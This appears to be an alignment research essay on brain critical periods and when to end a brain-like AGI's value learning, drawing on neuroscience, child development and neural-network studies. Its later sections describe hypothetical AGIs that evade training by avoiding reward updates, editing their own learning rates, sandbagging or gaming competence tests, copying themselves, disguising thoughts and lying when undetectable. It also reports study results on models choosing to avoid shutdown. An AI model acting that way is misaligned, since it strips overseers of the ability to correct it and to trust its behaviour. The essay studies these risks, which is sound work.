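An enzyme that breaks down some of the sugar chains in these nets restores plasticity in adult animals. This alone does not prove that the nets limit plasticity, because only 2% of the molecules carrying those chains are in the nets, and the rest are spread through the surrounding tissue (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021, *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*). Stronger evidence comes from mice that lack a protein needed to assemble the nets. Their nets are vestigial, and their visual cortex stays plastic in adulthood.

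Another structural brake involves myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Two myelin proteins that bind to the Nogo receptor on neurons become more abundant during the critical period. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* (Starkey, Horstick and Ackerman, 2023) describes an experiment on mice without this receptor. Closing one eye when they were 45 to 49 days old shifted their visual cortex's responses toward the open eye, but did not do so in normal mice. Mice without Nogo-A, one of the two proteins, gave the same result as mice without the receptor.

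Functional brakes change how neurons signal to each other and need not form a physical barrier. For example, the protein Lynx1 makes certain receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine less responsive. LeBlanc and Fagiolini report that the brains of mice without Lynx1 remain plastic into adulthood.

The two kinds of brake overlap. The Nogo receptor seems to limit plasticity during development partly by affecting when parvalbumin cells mature, and perineuronal nets may act through the same cells. LeBlanc and Fagiolini suggest that the brakes share an effect on the balance between excitation and inhibition. But inhibition alone may not close the critical period. Drugs that reduced inhibition in adult rats increased plasticity but did not restore the full shift seen in young animals.

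The same protein, Otx2, may help both open and close the period. It travels into the visual cortex from elsewhere, including the retina, and collects mainly in parvalbumin cells. Bernard and Prochiantz (2016), in *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity*, propose that the first Otx2 to arrive helps these cells mature and opens the period. As more accumulates, it promotes the growth of the nets, which close the period about 20 days later. The nets then help the cells capture more Otx2, which maintains the nets. If researchers block the supply of Otx2 in adult mice, the nets shrink and plasticity returns.

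Gegenhuber and colleagues identified another part of the closing process in astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons. When a young mouse first sees light, its level of the stress hormone corticosterone rises. The hormone activates a receptor in astrocytes, which helps them mature. Without the receptor, nearby parvalbumin cells had thinner nets.

The researchers then removed the receptor from astrocytes in the visual cortex of mice at least 30 days old, waited for the change to take effect, and closed one eye for three or four days. The cortex shifted towards the open eye in these mice, but not in mice that kept the receptor. Each group had only four or five animals. The result shows that the receptor restrains plasticity in mature mice, but the researchers say only that it "may contribute" to the closure of the critical period.

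Closure is therefore an active process, with brakes that the adult brain has to maintain. The 2026 review *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement During Cerebellar Circuit* also describes it that way. Losing a single brake can restore some plasticity, so having many does not make the closed state especially secure. If a brain-like AGI's freeze worked similarly, its designers could not assume that the AGI had lost the ability to change, or that several safeguards would back each other up.

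### Different circuits, different times

No single event ends plasticity throughout the brain. Parvalbumin cells mature at different times in different regions, which Carulli and Verhaagen think helps produce a sequence of critical periods. Perineuronal nets also form on different schedules. In rodents, they appear as separate critical periods end in the visual cortex, the area that handles touch from the whiskers, and the amygdala. In the amygdala, the nets affect whether an animal can erase a learned fear. In songbirds, they mature in the song areas as the period for learning to sing ends.

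LeBlanc and Fagiolini describe critical periods as a hierarchy that starts in the primary sensory areas and moves towards areas with more complex functions. This order might be expected partly because later stages of processing depend on reliable signals from earlier ones. Gorzek and Trachtenberg reject this sequence. They think the whole cortex starts learning as soon as sensory signals reach it, and that only particular connections later become permanent. In the primary visual cortex, these are the connections from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. As the animal gains experience, these connections lose NMDA receptors, which they need to change.

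Wiesel's experiments on monkeys give some support to the idea that parts of one brain area can settle at different times. In monkeys that had one eye closed at about one year of age, the incoming connections from the thalamus looked the same as in an adult, but cells elsewhere in the visual cortex still came to respond more to the open eye.

Whichever account is correct, a designer who copied the brain would use different stopping dates for different parts of the system. The brain appears to fix some basic features of perception and leave other connections free to build on them. Freezing an AGI's simplest concepts and letting the rest develop may not limit concept shift in a concept such as honesty, which has no obvious counterpart among the connections that settle in the visual cortex. Those connections respond to features such as the angle of an edge.

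Age is also an unreliable guide to when a period will end, because the timing differs widely between species and depends on experience even within a species. The period closes by about day 40 in mice, according to the 2025 review *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. Wiesel puts its end at three to four months in cats and one and a half to two years in macaques.

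When animals are reared in darkness, their visual cortex produces less BDNF, their parvalbumin cells mature late, and the critical period is also late. If they stay in the dark from birth to adulthood, perineuronal nets do not form properly, but the nets can recover once the animals move into a normal cycle of light and dark. Vision therefore supplies the patterns that shape the circuit and also helps to start the processes that later stop the circuit from changing.

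Researchers can reproduce some of light's effects in mice kept in the dark. Darkness does not delay the critical period in mice that produce extra BDNF. Gegenhuber and colleagues gave corticosterone to mice kept in the dark, starting around the age when their eyes open, and partly restored the missing perineuronal nets. So age matters less than whether the right signals have reached the cells. For an AGI, the equivalent would be a freeze that depended on what the agent had experienced rather than on a fixed number of training steps.

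### What adults keep, and what is known in people

Plasticity becomes weaker and more selective in adulthood, but it does not disappear. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that connections within the cortex keep changing throughout life, even after those from the thalamus have settled. They give the example of language. Adults can learn a new one, but people who did not hear certain speech sounds early in life may permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. Some areas may also stay more flexible than others. In the prefrontal cortex, which remains highly plastic, adult perineuronal nets have a looser, more granular structure, like the nets elsewhere in the brains of very young animals.

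There is good evidence that people have a critical period for vision, though it comes mostly from patients and not from controlled experiments. A child with a cataract or misaligned eyes may develop amblyopia, a permanent weakness in one eye. Adults who develop cataracts usually see normally again after surgery, even if they have had them for years. Some children who wore a patch over one eye for a short time later had weaker vision in that eye, and the loss depended on their age at the time.

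Estimates vary for when the critical period for vision ends in humans. Wiesel suggested it may last until somewhere between the ages of five and ten, with the greatest susceptibility in the first year. Heimel and colleagues give a range from six months to eight years, and LeBlanc and Fagiolini also use eight as the age by which doctors must correct an eye condition. These figures come from treating such conditions, so they are weak evidence of when other human circuits settle.

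The cat experiments are a reasonable guide to human vision. Mitchell (2025), in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods to Let Me See*, notes that kittens share important features of visual organisation with primates, including the ability to see depth by combining images from the two eyes. Much less is certain about the molecules involved in humans. Nearly all the experiments on triggers and brakes used mice or rats, partly because their genes are easy to alter, and species are known to differ. For example, perineuronal nets mainly surround inhibitory cells in the rodent cortex, but in primates they also surround many excitatory cells in the areas for movement and touch.

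Humans have these nets, and Gegenhuber and colleagues found signs that the astrocyte mechanism may exist in people too. They reanalysed data from human brain tissue and saw that the DNA sites where the hormone receptor binds became more accessible in astrocytes from late pregnancy onwards. Many of the genes that the receptor controls in mice also became more active and peaked in adolescence. The human data show which genes were active, but not whether the receptor limits plasticity or helps close a critical period.

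## Whether human motives and values have critical periods

A designer who wants to stop an AGI's value learning needs to know whether motives, such as whom an animal seeks out or what it fears, have critical periods as vision does, and whether human moral values have them too. The evidence is strongest for the senses, weaker for motives, and weakest for moral values.

Whether human motives and values have critical periods depends largely on whether later experience can undo the effects of early experience. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* (Dehorter and Del Pino, 2020) uses this test to distinguish critical periods from sensitive ones, though it notes that scientists have not agreed on a definition.

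### Learning whom to stay close to

The clearest example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns whom to follow. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz noticed that ducklings follow whoever moves within their sight just after they hatch. If nobody appears until later, they do not imprint at all. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox think this is probably a true critical period (*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, 2019).

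Imprinting concerns a motive, because it determines what the duckling will try to stay near. But the duckling hatches ready to follow something, and experience only supplies the target. An AGI that worked this way would have a built-in drive and learn only its target. Learning which person counts as its supervisor, for example, is much simpler than learning honesty.

In mammals the effects of early experience are broader and seem easier to reverse. Nelson and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed rhesus macaque mothers from the social group when their infants were one week, one month or three months old. The earlier the loss, the more disturbed the infant's behaviour, and many of the abnormalities lasted into adulthood. However, when other researchers put motherless monkeys with younger ones, many of the harmful effects appeared to reverse.

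Human infants usually become attached to particular caregivers by seven to nine months of age, and only extreme neglect prevents it. Nelson and colleagues think there is a sensitive period for forming a secure attachment. The best evidence comes from a trial they ran in Romania.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised controlled trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how it began in 2001. The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat. Some children went to foster families that the researchers had found and trained, and the others stayed in the institutions. Without the draw, the healthiest children might have left first, which would have made foster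 care look better than it was. For comparison, the researchers recruited 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

The researchers did not interfere with later decisions about the children, so many of those assigned to stay in institutions also moved to families eventually. By the age of about 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pools nearly 20 years of results and compares the children by their original assignment. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, but probably understates how much leaving an institution helps a child.

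*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review, found that children placed in foster care before 24 months were more likely to have secure attachments than those placed later, which suggests that age matters for attachment. Most studies that found no effect of age covered an age range of less than two years. In one, every child had moved between 6.5 and 19 months, so the study could not have detected a change at 24 months.

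This is weaker evidence than the comparison between foster care and institutions, because the draw did not decide the age at which a child was placed. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* notes that it is hard to separate the timing of deprivation from its duration in studies of institutional care. If each extra month did equal harm, children placed later would still do worse, even without a critical period.

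Some effects of neglect also faded faster than others. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that when the Bucharest children's care improved, inhibited symptoms, such as not seeking comfort, decreased more quickly than disinhibited symptoms, such as being overly familiar with strangers. Other studies found that disinhibited symptoms persisted in children living with foster and adoptive families, but a more recent one found that both kinds tend to decrease.

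The benefits of foster care lasted. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found lower irritability at age 16, and in early adulthood the foster care group scored 9 IQ points higher on average, a substantial effect of 0.6 standard deviations. None of these results measures what the children came to value.

Early deprivation may also cause lasting harm by impairing a child's ability to learn. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* links early deprivation to later depression and social problems through its effect on associative learning, the ability to learn which events go together. An AGI whose value learning has been frozen is more like a child who learns normally but has passed the age for forming attachments than one whose learning is impaired.

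### How rats unlearn fear

Experiments on learned fear in rats give better-controlled evidence about a motive, because the fear determines what the animal avoids. Typically, researchers repeatedly play a noise and then shock the rat's foot, until the rat freezes at the noise alone. They then keep playing the noise without the shock, and the freezing fades. This is called extinction, and under the simple TD rule it would erase the learned value.

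*From Resilience to Vulnerability* describes three ways in which the fear can return in adult rats: when the rat hears the noise in a different place, after another unpleasant event, or as time passes. The standard explanation is that the rat keeps its original memory and learns a second one, that the noise is now safe, and this second memory holds the fear back.

Rats aged 17 days do not relapse in any of these ways, so extinction at that age may erase the fear. At 24 days, extinction works as it does in adults and depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. When researchers temporarily silenced this area before extinction, the older rats retained less of what they learned, but the 17-day-old rats were unaffected.

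Stress can make the change happen earlier. In one set of experiments, researchers separated rat pups from their mothers for three hours at a time between the 2nd and 14th days after birth. At 17 days old, these pups relapsed after extinction, as older rats do. The review proposes that stress causes the molecular brakes known from sensory areas to mature early. It reports that, as of 2013, there was no known research on whether extinction changes in the same way in humans.

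An adult rat can still learn new fears, and it can learn that an old danger has passed, but it seems to lose the ability to erase the old fear. This looks more like a change in how the rat learns than an end to its learning. If an AGI learned the same way, its designers might think they had corrected a bad value, but the value could return in a new setting.

### What twins suggest about adult desires

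Byrnes thinks that most human desires never become fixed. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he contrasts two accounts of growing up. In the first, which he calls "learn-then-get-stuck", children acquire ways of thinking and behaving and keep them for life. In the second, people continue to learn, and settle into whatever their innate reward function favours in their current surroundings. He accepts the first for regional accents and some childhood phobias, but believes the second is true of most desires.

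His main evidence comes from studies of twins and adopted children. Identical twins share almost all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. The simplest analysis divides the variation in a trait into three parts: genes (A), the environment that siblings share (C), and everything else (E), including measurement error. The correlation between identical twins should equal A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins should equal ½A + C. The difference between the two correlations is half of A, from which C and E can be calculated. The table applies this to three invented traits.

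| Invented trait | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes (A) | Shared environment (C) | Everything else (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing has no effect | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Upbringing has a strong effect | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Genes act in combination | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

Personality seems to fit the first row of the table. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) put the heritability of the five main personality traits at about 0.40 to 0.60, and report that growing up together adds no similarity beyond what genes explain.

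The third row gives an impossible negative result because the simple analysis assumes that the effects of separate genes add up. Fraternal twins share a smaller proportion of gene combinations than of single genes, so if combinations matter, the analysis can hide a real effect of upbringing. In another essay, *Heritability*, Byrnes therefore relies more on adoption studies, which avoid this problem and also usually find that upbringing has little effect on adult traits.

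Byrnes says that parenting affects children while they are young but that these effects fade later. If childhood rewards fixed adult desires, people raised in the same home should be noticeably more alike as adults. Instead, as people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living and keep those that appeal to their innate drives. Those drives differ partly because of genes, which would explain why identical twins turn out alike.

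The rat experiments complicate Byrnes's earlier example of the mouse that stops expecting cheese. He may be right that behaviour generally follows current rewards, but a learned response that an animal no longer shows may still be stored and may return.

Byrnes's argument also has a tension. He thinks parents never had much control over their children's rewards, because they cannot see their child's thoughts and might offer praise a few times a day, while the child might enjoy a defiant thought 3,000 times. But if parents have so little control, siblings could grow up to be no more alike than their genes make them even if all value learning stopped at 18. The fading of parental influence is better evidence for continued learning, but it only shows that the patterns of childhood are not final, which could also be true if value learning stopped at 25.

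### What the twin studies cannot detect

These studies explain differences between people, so they can miss the effect of an experience that nearly everyone has. Almost all children grow up using both eyes, so early visual experience would account for little of the variation in adult eyesight, even though a child deprived of it may never see normally. A minimum of affection and care could be just as necessary for human motives, and its effect just as hard to detect.

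Byrnes applies his conclusion only to fairly common middle-class ways of raising children, and thinks extreme abuse or neglect could well change what someone is like as an adult. The Bucharest results therefore do not contradict the twin studies.

Another objection is that parents may treat two children very differently, and the simple analysis counts any resulting difference under "everything else". Byrnes cites Turkheimer and Waldron's review of studies that directly measured differences in siblings' environments, including their parenting, friends and teachers. None of these differences had an effect distinguishable from zero. Much of what makes siblings different remains unexplained, and some of it may be luck or measurement error.

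Culture is harder to rule out, because most of these studies compare families within one country. Byrnes concedes that if Nelson Mandela had an identical twin who had lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, the twin would probably have had quite different goals. This suggests that culture matters but doesn't show at what age, since the imaginary twin spends both childhood and adulthood there. Comparing people who moved between cultures at different ages would be a better test. If values had a critical period, those who moved as adults would largely keep their old values however long they stayed.

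Personality is also different from morality. Two people can score the same on sociability and conscientiousness when one defends slavery and the other wants to abolish it. Results on politics and religion come closer to values, and upbringing sometimes matters there. Byrnes cites studies that found a strong effect of shared environment on religious affiliation and political party identification, but not on how liberal or conservative people are overall. His explanation is that people pick a side early, often keep it for life, and find a position within it that suits them. Loyalty to a group can evidently last, but the result for overall ideology gives little support to the idea that childhood fixes political values.

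### Stability without an end to learning

Adults do become more settled. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2015) examined how well people keep their rank relative to one another as they age. This stability is close to its maximum by age 10 for cognitive ability, but not until age 30 for personality. The increase for personality is due entirely to environmental factors. If a critical period were responsible for it, that period would have to end long after childhood.

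But stability does not show that learning has stopped. In the earlier lever example, the agent's value reached about 0.90 after 22 trials. The next trial would raise it by only 0.01, although the learning rate was the same as at the start, because the value was already close to the reward. It would move quickly again if the reward changed. Adults whose work, friends and daily lives stay much the same could be stable for the same reason. To find out, researchers would have to check whether they remain stable when those circumstances change.

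According to the "impressionable years" hypothesis in political science, people form lasting political attitudes in adolescence and early adulthood and change them less afterwards. If it is correct, something close to values may have a late sensitive period. Byrnes points to contrary evidence, such as the large shift in American opinion in favour of gay marriage. But national opinion changes partly because younger people replace older ones, which would happen even if every adult's views were fixed. He also mentions the spread of mobile phones and Facebook, which is even weaker evidence because people can take up a new technology to satisfy desires they already had. Following the same individuals for decades would be more informative than either.

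Values could also persist without any loss of plasticity. A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* points out that there are far more possible ways of living than anyone can try. Early experience may lead a person into one part of that range, and although nothing prevents them from leaving, reaching some of the other parts could take more than a lifetime.

People may behave well partly because others keep giving them reasons to. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that antisocial behaviour is limited largely because people depend on one another and often get caught. Byrnes agrees, and says he cites human kindness only to show that it is possible, not that it is common. On his account, kind people also keep feeling bad when they think about someone suffering. Both the social pressure and the bad feelings work through rewards and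 punishments that continue throughout life.

The evidence supports early critical periods for some social and emotional circuits, most clearly in ducklings and rats and less certainly in neglected children. It does not show that a general shutdown of learning keeps human morality stable, so a designer who proposes to freeze an AGI's values at maturity cannot cite human adults as proof that this works.

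## When to end the value-learning phase

Designers cannot copy a date from human development, so anyone who still wants to end an AGI's value learning has to choose the moment on other grounds. If the phase ends too early, the agent's values stop changing before it has the concepts they depend on. For example, an agent that does not yet understand that other people have beliefs cannot value honesty, although it may already like saying certain words. If the phase ends too late, the agent has had time to learn the flaws in its reward function or has become capable enough to interfere with its own training.

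### The interval before an agent can interfere

Byrnes faced this timing problem in his 2023 plan to set the value of "human flourishing" by hand. The designers could not do this at the start because the AGI's world-model would not yet contain the concept. He suggested training the AGI purely for capability at first. He hoped it would understand human flourishing long before it was willing and able to undermine its developers, make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts. The designers would edit its values in between. He accepted that this might fail but did not think the problem looked unsolvable.

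He said it might help if the designers confined the AGI so that it had little opportunity to interfere. They could also begin with passive learning, in which the AGI predicts what comes next in videos or text and takes no actions. It could then learn human concepts without getting any practice at pursuing goals.

The interval may open early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that developers begin training current AIs on a vast amount of human writing. The models therefore have to grasp what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early. A brain-like AGI that started with similar material might do the same, but one that started in a robot body or a simulated world might not encounter these concepts until much later.

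But understanding honesty is different from wanting to be honest. In the 2023 plan, the designers supply the value themselves, so they need to wait only until the agent understands honesty. If they rely on reward to supply the value, they have to wait until the agent wants to be honest. If it learns to seem honest first, as Byrnes now expects, there may be no point in the interval when freezing value learning would preserve an honest motive.

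Setting the value by hand avoids this problem but requires the designers to find the right concept. They could look for neurons that become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but those neurons might represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes proposed checking when else the neurons fire and what they connect to. He expected more trouble with a concept like "I am being corrigible and helpful". To locate it, the designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and its actions would not show whether it was sincere. So the designers may find it hardest to check whether the AGI is ready to be given corrigibility, the value they would most need if they later had to correct the others.

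The end of the interval may also be hard to see, because an agent can interfere with its value learning without touching its code. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AGI could likewise avoid any situation in which reward would change its desires. This takes foresight and some understanding of its own learning, but no access to its code. Its designers would see very little change while value learning was on, and might conclude that its values had settled. An AGI with access to its code could lower its own learning rates, or give itself a way to inspect and undo updates.

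Whether its values at the time were good or bad, the agent would then have chosen the closing date, and the designers would not.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines developers who ask for his advice when they already have a powerful brain-like AGI that lies, cheats and covers its tracks. The interval for ending that AGI's value-learning phase has already passed. But he also assumes that training a new one from scratch takes little computing power, so the developers could try again quickly. If he is right, ending the phase at the wrong time need not be a permanent mistake, as long as somebody notices it before the agent can do serious harm.

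### What a bad start does to an artificial network

How much the timing matters depends partly on whether later learning can repair a bad start. Experiments on artificial neural networks show that it sometimes cannot, even when learning stays on.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) simulated a cataract in neural networks that were learning to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel pictures. For the first part of training, they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained the networks on the sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole collection), so every network saw as many sharp pictures as one that had never seen a blurred picture.

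If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. The researchers also blurred the pictures for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The network was most sensitive to blur at around epoch 30, while it was still improving quickly, and a blur late in training had little or no effect.

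Achille and colleagues found a similar critical period, on a longer timescale, when they held the learning rate constant, so the steadily falling rate in the main experiment does not fully explain why the network became harder to change. A network can therefore become hard to change in some respects while its learning rate stays above zero. The designers of an AGI might freeze a value long after they had lost the ability to reshape it.

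The type of fault mattered too. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling their labels caused no lasting damage once the researchers corrected the fault. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, whereas it wrongly learns from blurred pictures that real ones contain no fine detail.

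Of these faults, wrong labels are the most like wrong rewards, and the network recovered from them easily. Blur is more like a world-model with crude concepts. If the comparison holds for an AGI, it would be easier to correct the agent's values, while learning is still on, than to repair badly formed concepts. It might also be safer to start value learning late than with half-formed concepts. But the comparison is loose, because these networks learned from labelled pictures and had no separate value function.

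Critical periods in the brain involve biochemical brakes, but an artificial network can have a critical period without them. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) built an especially simple network with two pathways, comparable to two eyes, and temporarily stopped one pathway from learning. Each layer of the network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so the layers together can compute only what a single layer could.

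| When one pathway could not learn | What happened by the end of training |
|---|---|
| Epochs 0 to 150 | The other pathway had learned all the features |
| Middle of training | The other pathway had taken over only the features not yet learned when the block began |
| Epochs 750 to 900 | Almost no effect; both pathways shared every feature equally |

So the network had no single critical period. Each feature was vulnerable until the network had learned it, and the network learned the strongest features first. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that critical periods depend mainly on how many layers the network has and how the data are structured.

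Their result shows how a critical period can arise, but it is weaker evidence of permanent harm, because the two pathways together still learned the task and the early block changed only how they divided the work. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, had also found that a deep linear network eventually abandons a poor early solution, but ordinary networks, which are nonlinear, did not. They blurred one half of each picture early in training, then trained the network on normal pictures for 180 epochs. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units in the last layer before the output responded only to the half that had always been sharp.

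This kind of internal damage may barely affect a network's accuracy, so a performance test could miss it. But when Kleinman and colleagues also trained their networks to reconstruct one source of information from the other, the networks became much more resistant to early faults. Designers who worry about a bad start may therefore do better to change how the AGI learns its concepts than to search for the perfect time to end value learning.

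### When language models learn values best

Researchers now study the question about values more directly in language models. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, then post-train it to make it helpful and safe. Much of the work on values has focused on post-training, but in 2026 two groups reported what happens when training introduces values earlier.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added safety material at the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or not at all. This material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Until they added it, the models trained only on safe text.

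Straight after pretraining, the models that had started receiving the material 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest in ordinary use, and those that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe. Models that received the material from the beginning refused fewer harmless requests, and their internal activity distinguished safe from harmful text more clearly. They also did best with a method of generating text in which the model has learned to predict a warning tag on harmful passages and the software drops any continuation likely to lead to one.

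The best starting point is less clear after further training on harmless maths problems, which can weaken a model's safety. Sam and colleagues favour 20% to 60% in their abstract, but 0% or 20% in a caption. Because the safety material, once introduced, continued until pretraining ended, an earlier start also meant more of it in total, so the experiment does not separate timing from quantity. For the same reason, the results do not show when to stop teaching values.

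Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found large benefits from a late start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. They then described such situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Models trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them. On questions the researchers had generated no documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

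The difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the documents only in the last 10% of the base model's training. This is hard to reconcile with an early critical period for values, at least in models of this kind. But the test measures which action the model picks for an "AI assistant" in a multiple-choice question, and a model may pick the right answer without having a motive that would persist in other situations.

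A third set of models read extra documents about AIs behaving badly. At first they chose the misaligned action slightly more often, 51% of the time, but after post-training they did better than the models without extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later. Together with the poor result for safe text alone, this gives designers a reason to show an AGI some bad examples before its values are fixed. Otherwise, it might end the value-learning phase without a clear idea of what to avoid.

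Neither group froze a model's values while its knowledge kept growing, so the experiments are mainly a reason not to assume that values must be learned first.

### Three closing rules

Designers could end value learning at a fixed time, when the agent passes a test of competence, or separately for each value. An invented timetable shows what the choice involves. Suppose an AGI in training reaches these points:

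| Value | Week when the agent has the concept | Week when it can exploit the reward for that value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when told | 4 | 15 |
| Honesty | 10 | 30 |
| Respecting consent | 20 | 40 |

No single date for ending value learning would work, because it would have to come after week 20, when the agent learns the last concept, and before week 15, when the first exploit becomes possible. Separate dates could work, because each value has its own interval. But if the agent learns to control its own value learning in week 18, no date would work for consent either.

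In general, let C be the time when the agent has the concept, E the time when it can exploit the reward for that value, and I the time when it can interfere with its own learning. A value's closing time T has to satisfy

C < T < the earlier of E and I.

With one date for everything, T has to satisfy this for every value at once.

| Closing rule | What the designers must measure | How failure would show |
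|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | How fast earlier agents reached C, E and I | Agents closed on the same date turn out differently |
| Test of competence | Whether the agent has the intended concept and motive, and how close it is to E and I | Good test results, then bad behaviour in situations the test did not cover |
| Separate closure | The same for each value, and the relative strength of values that are still changing | A value that has not changed stops affecting decisions |

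Ending the phase at a fixed time is the simplest rule, and the agent cannot shift the date by doing well or badly on a test. But the right date for one agent may be wrong for another. If a new AGI learned twice as fast as the one in the timetable, its interval for honesty would run from week 5 to week 15. Ending value learning in week 20 would suit the old agent but be five weeks too late for the new one. In the picture experiments, changing the network's depth or training settings altered its critical period. Timing in the brain also varies between circuits and with experience.

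A test of competence can adapt to the agent's speed, but the designers need a test that distinguishes the intended value from close substitutes. In the earlier honesty example, both agents behaved identically until they could lie without being detected. Ordinary behaviour would therefore reveal the difference only when the phase should already have ended.

Byrnes uses himself as an example of how a test could mislead. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. An agent with only that motive would pass any test in which getting caught seemed possible, and might start lying once it was powerful enough to be sure it wouldn't be caught. But he notes that people also take pride in being honest, and may care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can never catch them. A test would have to tell these motives apart, which probably means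 examining the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. There is some precedent for measuring learning from the inside. Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's answers depended on its connections, and this rose and fell with the network's sensitivity to blur.

An agent that understood the rule could also manipulate the test. It might fail on purpose to keep its values open to change, or pass early to protect its current values. A deadline for ending the phase would limit how long the agent could delay by failing, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from passing early.

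Ending learning separately for each value fits the evidence best, since different features and brain circuits settle at different times. It would also let the agent keep learning to value helpful steps, such as recharging its battery, after it had stopped learning the important values.

In the honesty example, if the designers freeze only the weight on "honest", at 0.5, the weight on "not caught" can keep changing. That weight adds the same amount to an undetected lie as to an undetected honest act, so the honest act will always be worth 0.5 more, before any side benefit. The agent will therefore resist a lie with a side benefit of 0.2, however much the "not caught" weight changes. But if the agent also keeps learning to want the side benefit, and the value it places on that benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it will lie even though its value for honesty hasn't changed.

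This is why the 2023 plan limited the strength of every other desire. Byrnes expected a helpful step to acquire less value than the goal it served, which would keep the desire for that step subordinate to the goal most of the time. He conceded that the AGI might still reflect on what it cared about and decide to pursue the steps at the goal's expense.

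## Which signals should permit learning

A closing date permanently stops the agent from learning a value. Designers could instead build a gate that opens and closes from moment to moment, so that an experience changes the agent's values only when a particular signal comes with it. Many connections in the brain seem to work this way. For an AGI, the hard part is choosing the signal, because a gate can protect a bad value as well as a good one.

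### A trace that waits for a signal

Neurons fire within milliseconds, but grasping a cup takes about a second, and any reward comes later. By then the activity that produced the movement has ended, so a connection between neurons has to stay open to change until the outcome arrives.

The usual theoretical answer is the eligibility trace, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) review in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*. When the neurons on both sides of a connection are active together, they leave a temporary molecular flag there. The flag soon fades, and the connection's strength changes only if a further signal arrives before the flag is gone. That signal is often a neuromodulator, a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many neurons at once. Theorists call this a three-factor rule because it needs activity in the sending neuron, activity in the receiving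 neuron and the broadcast signal.

Let e be the size of the trace. If joint activity sets e to 1 and nothing renews it, the trace decays at a rate proportional to its size:

de/dt = −e/τ, which gives e(t) = exp(−t/τ)

The decay constant τ is the time the trace takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. If a brief signal of strength M arrives at time t, the connection's weight w changes by

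Δw = η × M × e(t)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose τ is one second, η is 0.1 and M is 1. A signal after 0.5 seconds meets a trace of 0.61 and changes the weight by 0.061. A signal after 2 seconds changes it by only 0.014. If no signal comes, M is 0 and the weight stays the same. A negative M lowers the weight, so the signal can control the direction of learning as well as whether it happens.

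The best value of τ depends on how long actions take. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for her bottle and is rewarded immediately when she succeeds on the third attempt. If her attempts are one second apart, a τ of one second leaves traces of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 for the three attempts, so she learns mostly from the one that worked. With a τ of ten seconds, the traces are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, and she learns the two failures almost as well as the success. If τ were much shorter than a second, she would learn nothing from a slightly late reward. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, though they had hardly any measurements until about 2015.

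In models of reward learning, M is the reward minus the expected reward, much like the error in the TD rule. It therefore determines what the connection learns as well as when. Designers who want to separate the two can add another factor, G, which is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed:

Δw = η × G × M × e

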